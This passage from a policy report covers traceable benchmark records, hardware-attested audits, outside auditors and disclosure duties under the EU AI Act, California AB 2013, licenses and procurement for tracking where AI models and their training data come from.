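Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the critics work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs large developers to keep submitting theirs. LMArena says that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit several. It nevertheless promised to state this explicitly. It also promised to mark a score as provisional if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, which readers who see only the winning score need to know.

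### What a traceable score would record

Batzner and colleagues' shared format records the conditions of each test, including whether the tester worked for the model's developer. If a setting is unknown, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default. The database can therefore keep both conflicting MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, each with its own conditions. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how a score on a model's page can link to the full record.

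Applied to o3's two FrontierMath scores, a basic record would have prevented some of the confusion:

| | December 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Over 25% | About 10% |
| Model | Prerelease o3 | Released o3 |
| Test version | The December problem set | A later set with a different number of problems |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| Who paid for the problems | OpenAI | OpenAI |
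| Developer's prior access | Most problems and solutions | Most problems and solutions |

A complete record would add a hash of the weights, the number of variants the developer tried and the limits on each attempt. Epoch publishes its current FrontierMath prompt and code, and allows a model up to a million tokens per problem. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists its donors and the amounts they gave. Prior access to the questions is the hardest entry to check, because usually only the developer knows what its staff did with them.

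### Tests in protected hardware

A test can also run in trusted hardware. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer supplies encrypted weights and the auditor supplies encrypted questions, so neither sees the other's material. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model, the questions and the testing code. Later, the same kind of hardware can show users that the model answering them is the one that passed.

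They tried this with a small Llama model on ordinary processors:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with protection | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of processor cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics chip, no protection | $0.12 | 202 |

By the paper's own prices, the protected test costs about 48 times as much as a test on a graphics chip. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for the unprotected processor, and protection roughly doubles that cost. At the prototype's speed, a model that used a million tokens on each of FrontierMath's 338 problems would need almost six years. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could cut the overhead to a factor of about five.

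The hardware also required a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on MMLU, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics chip. The signed result therefore applies only to the compressed model. Such a system could have tested OpenAI's models on FrontierMath without giving OpenAI the solutions. It can't undo earlier exposure to the questions, and it would certify a score even if the test were full of errors.

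### Outside auditors

Outside auditors are increasingly choosing the tests and interpreting the results. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements a voluntary White House accord from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to check against. In Illinois, large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

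An auditor is also an intermediary. A company could quote a favorable audit result without saying which model the auditor examined, what the auditor was allowed to see or who paid for the audit. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that audits can enable "fairwashing", or making an unfair system look fair.

A passing verdict is stronger evidence when the auditor fails more of the unsound models. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a model is sound, and the auditor passes 98% of sound models. If the auditor also passes 90% of unsound models, a pass raises the buyer's estimate only to 81%. If the auditor passes 20% of them, the estimate rises to 95%. The buyer sees the same verdict in both cases, so auditors should publish their failure rates along with their methods.

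A published failure rate doesn't show whether auditors failed the right models. A regulator could find out by slipping test models into the auditors' normal work, with the developers' cooperation. Some would have been trained on the benchmark, some would have an undisclosed base model, and others would come with the best of 30 scores presented as the only one. Including sound models would reveal false alarms. The regulator would also need to compare the auditors' findings with the developers' own reports, because an auditor who only repeats what a developer has disclosed adds nothing.

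A second experiment could measure the effect on readers by giving professional buyers either the developer's report alone, the report with an auditor's name and verdict, or the report with the auditor's full findings. Each buyer would predict how the model will do on new tests and say how confident they are. If the name and verdict made buyers more confident but no more accurate, the auditor's reputation would be adding credibility to the developer's report without giving buyers any information.

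## Who must answer for what is inherited

Auditors and test tools can check a model's history only if someone kept a record of it, and few publishers keep a full record unless someone makes them. The duty to keep one could fall on the source of a dataset or base model, the intermediary that changed it or passed it on, the company that sells the final product, or the platform that hosts the files.

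The people who trained a base model know what they put into it, and nobody else can fully reconstruct that later. One good record from them would serve every model built from theirs. But some data sources are pirate libraries, which can't be relied on to provide such records, and no developer can know what other people will do to its model.

A rule would have the most to correct among intermediaries, since the license audits found that most terms disappear when a dataset becomes a model. Only the fine-tuner knows what it changed. But many intermediaries are hobbyists or volunteers with no lawyer to ask.

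The final builder has revenue and can choose its suppliers. If it had to answer for everything in its product, it would refuse undocumented components, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to keep records. Copyright law already tends to work this way. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the company had to answer for pirated books that other people had collected. However, a builder can't document training it didn't observe.

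Hugging Face could reach nearly every publisher by changing one upload form, and its software could compare a model's license with that of its parent model. But the company sees only what uploaders declare, and if it were liable for false labels, it would probably delete many harmless models.

These arguments are compatible, because each party knows something the others don't. A sensible rule would require each party to supply the facts it can easily provide.

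### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of the responsibility for a general-purpose model on its "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and supplies it in the EU under their own name as part of a commercial activity, even for free. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. When a developer uploads a model to a hosting site, the provider is the developer, not the site. A group that publishes only a dataset, as LAION did, isn't a provider either.

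Article 53 sets out four main duties. The table follows the current text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Duty | Who gets the information | Applies to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation of training, testing and results | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | No |
| Documentation for companies that build the model into their own systems | Those companies | No |
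| A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including data-mining opt-outs | No recipient named | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

The open-source exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations.

The duty to provide documentation to other companies is the one most likely to keep a history intact from one business to the next. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says this documentation must cover the type and provenance of the training data and how the provider curated it. But the exemption removes this duty for many of the open models that others are built from. The guidelines state that an open release may reveal little about the training data, which is why providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary.

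Some models that people call open don't qualify for the exemption. To qualify, a model's license may require users to give credit or to share modified versions on the same terms, but it can't otherwise restrict use. Alder-7B, the invented base model from the earlier examples, has a license that forbids medical use, so if the model counts as general-purpose, Alder Labs would owe full documentation to companies that build on it. Most AI-specific licenses with lists of banned uses would also disqualify a model for the same reason.

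Providers must write the public summary on the European Commission's template, which covers public and private datasets, scraped material, user data and synthetic data. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary, providers list the crawlers' names, the collection period and the top 10% of domains for scraped material. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A photographer could learn that a developer had scraped the website of the agency that sells her pictures, but not whether the data included any of them. If she published only on a small personal site, its domain would probably not be listed.

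Providers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to publish a summary, and can leave gaps if they explain why the information is unavailable. Many current models are built on these older ones, so this part of their history may stay undocumented for a while.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left these duties unchanged but amended Article 25, which concerns "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. A company that supplies a model for such a system must agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. This applies to publishers of general-purpose models even if they use an open-source license. If another company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must also tell that company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had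 clearly ruled out that use.

This comes close to a duty to disclose known flaws, but it will take time to have an effect because the amendments moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

### The one-third threshold

Fine-tuning another company's model doesn't normally make someone a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it does so only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model.

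A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback:

| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Other general-purpose | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

The fallbacks are normally stricter than the real threshold because they are a third of the usual minimum for each class. If a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, the real threshold would be 2 × 10^24, which is 60 times the fallback. Modifiers therefore have a reason to press the base model's developer for the training compute figure.

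A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But its public summary must also name the model it modified.

Cursor said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 came from its base, Kimi K2.5. By this report's own calculation, that leaves about three quarters for Cursor, or three times as much as the base.

For a typical small fine-tune, suppose that Alder Labs trained Alder-7B on 10 trillion tokens. Tern, the invented company that fine-tuned it, used 120,000 examples. If these average 500 tokens and Tern went through them three times, it trained on 180 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per weight per token:

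- Alder's training: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^13 = 4.2 × 10^23 operations
- Tern's training: 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.8 × 10^8) ≈ 7.6 × 10^18 operations

| | Composer 2 | Tern-Support-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's training divided by the base's | 3 | 0.000018 |
| Compared with the threshold | 9 times above | About 18,500 times below |
| Must the modifier publish a summary of its own data? | Yes | No |
| Must the modifier name the base model? | Yes | No |
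| Must the modifier describe the base's training data? | No | No |

The answers for Composer 2 assume that Cursor offers it in the EU and that it counts as general-purpose, which isn't certain for a model built for programming. If both assumptions hold, Cursor's summary should name Kimi K2.5, which the launch post left out. The summary could still omit everything about Kimi's own training data, which Moonshot would have to cover separately.

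Cursor might also face heavier duties. Composer 2's total computing is four times that of its base model, Kimi, so if Kimi's training took more than 2.5 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 would pass the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk.

Tern has no duties under Article 53. Merging and quantization use little or no training computation, so they would almost never cross the threshold for those duties. The European Commission wants this result and expects the high threshold to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. But Tern's customer may never hear of Alder-7B and so wouldn't know whose summary to look up.

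Small changes can add up, however. Suppose four companies in a row each add training equal to 30% of the original model's. Together they add 120%, which is 1.2 / 2.2, or 55%, of the final total. None of them crosses the threshold, so more than half of the final model's training could go undocumented.

The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a poor guide to inherited risk, since an adapter that takes little computing to train can weaken the model's safeguards. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications exceed the computing threshold today and says it may change its approach.

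If the base developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product there anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and must answer for the whole model. It would then have to publish a summary of training that somebody else carried out.

### Enforcement so far

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first choice. If those aren't enough, the office can demand information, test a model, or require a provider to withdraw it.

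The Commission first used the new powers in late August. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that hadn't published a training summary or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received copyright requests and that many developers had disclosed only sketchy information or none. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* also describes several major developers as slow to comply.

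The Commission had to write to more than 30 companies a year after the duty began, which suggests that the duty by itself didn't change much. The requests are weak evidence about what enforcement will do. They are a preliminary step before any formal investigation (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), and the Commission hasn't named the recipients. The total also combines companies that published nothing with companies that merely failed to answer a question.

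The rules may change again. The Commission is reviewing whether copyright owners get enough information about training data and may propose a new law in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

### Disclosure in California

California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data contains copyrighted works. The law has no computing threshold, and a company that fine-tunes a model counts as a developer if the fine-tuning materially changes how the system performs. Tern would therefore probably have to publish in California what it could keep private in the EU.

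But the law covers only data that the developer itself used, so a developer could still leave out the base model's data and even its name. The law also sets no penalty of its own. xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

### Licenses, gates and platform warnings

A license can require people to pass on a model's name. Under recent Llama licenses, anyone who distributes a model built with Llama must begin its name with "Llama", as in NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron models. NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B from Qwen weights, but their Apache-2.0 license has no such rule, and the model's name doesn't mention Qwen. This small comparison suggests that a simple, visible condition can survive where longer terms get lost. The EU exemption allows conditions that ensure credit, so an open-source publisher could add one.

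Private contracts are more flexible but protect only the parties to them, as Cursor's customers found.

Publishers on Hugging Face can already require users to log in and accept the terms before downloading a model. The European Commission lets publishers of open-source models verify users this way if the process doesn't unfairly discriminate, for example by country. The first user will see the terms, but if that person uploads a copy elsewhere, the next user may be able to download it without logging in or seeing them.

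A platform could warn a publisher when a model's label conflicts with its parent's or its dataset's. Deciding what counts as a conflict is hard, because the conflict rate Jewitt and colleagues found depended heavily on the rules used. Under the strictest rules, publishers would get so many warnings that they would soon ignore them. Dataset warnings would also cover few models at present, because most have no declared dataset.

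A better first step would be to show the parent's license next to the new one and ask the uploader to explain any difference. The platform wouldn't have to decide who is right, and a later user could read the explanation.

### Rules for government purchases

Governments can also refuse to buy a model unless the seller documents its origin. The US defense authorization act for 2026 directs the Defense Department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. Such a ban is easier to apply to a product with DeepSeek's name on it than to an American product fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained partly on DeepSeek's answers.

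Naver's removal from South Korea's contest shows what can happen when the definition of "origin" is unclear. A purchasing rule should therefore state in advance whether the term includes components, teacher models and earlier ancestors, and what evidence a bidder must keep. Governments don't need a new law to demand training records like those that cleared Upstage, but purchasing rules cover only companies that want the government's business.

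### Cost, openness and verification

Critics of mandatory disclosure worry that small and academic publishers could spend more time on paperwork than on the model. The EU rules spare most of these publishers. The Commission left noncommercial groups' research models out of the examples behind its 10^23 threshold because it thought they didn't represent what the Act should cover.

But this leniency leaves open part of the route that Baio described. Suppose a university trains a model for research, and a company fine-tunes it lightly and sells the result. The university may not be a provider, because it didn't act commercially, and the company may not be one either, because it changed the model too little. Unless the Commission treats the company's product as the first commercial supply of the university's model, nobody has to describe the university's data.

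A small duty on everyone who publishes a modified model would fix more of this than a lower threshold would. They would have to name the model's immediate parent and link to the parent's license. Hugging Face already has a field for the parent, so even a hobbyist could comply in a minute. A customer could then follow the links from Tern to Alder and find out who should have disclosed the base model's training data, though the rule wouldn't reveal the data itself.

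The rules could make developers more open or less. Detailed summaries give copyright owners evidence for lawsuits, so developers might withhold models from the EU. But closed models need summaries too, and open-source releases qualify for lighter duties. If the Commission enforces the rules evenly, developers could no longer avoid disclosure by closing a model. Developers who write detailed summaries will still take the greatest legal risk, however, if the Commission tolerates vague ones.

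The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders can't verify most of this. Providers that give the AI Office incomplete or misleading information risk a fine, and the office can demand access to a model and its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. With access to the weights, investigators could often check a claim about the base model with ancestry tests. But to check a list of scraped domains, they would need the company's own data records, which can be hard to get even in a lawsuit, as *Bartz v. Anthropic* showed.

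A few years of published enforcement results could settle much of this. The AI Office could pick summaries at random, confidentially compare them with the companies' training records, and report how many had serious omissions. If it found none in 30 checks, the true rate would probably be below 10%, and if it found none in 100, probably below 3%. If the rate was high and only these inspections had uncovered the omissions, that would show that the critics are right about self-reporting and that the duty needs regular audits to work.

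The office should also publish how many hours providers of different sizes spend on compliance, and how often copyright owners use a summary to negotiate a license or bring a claim. If small providers spend weeks on summaries that nobody uses, the template requires too much work for what it achieves.

To measure openness, researchers could track how many developers exclude the EU and repeat Longpre and colleagues' measurement of the share of downloads that go to models with disclosed and available training data. That share was already falling before enforcement began. If it recovers only among models that the EU rules cover, and new open releases don't decline, it will be hard to argue that the duties have made AI development less open.
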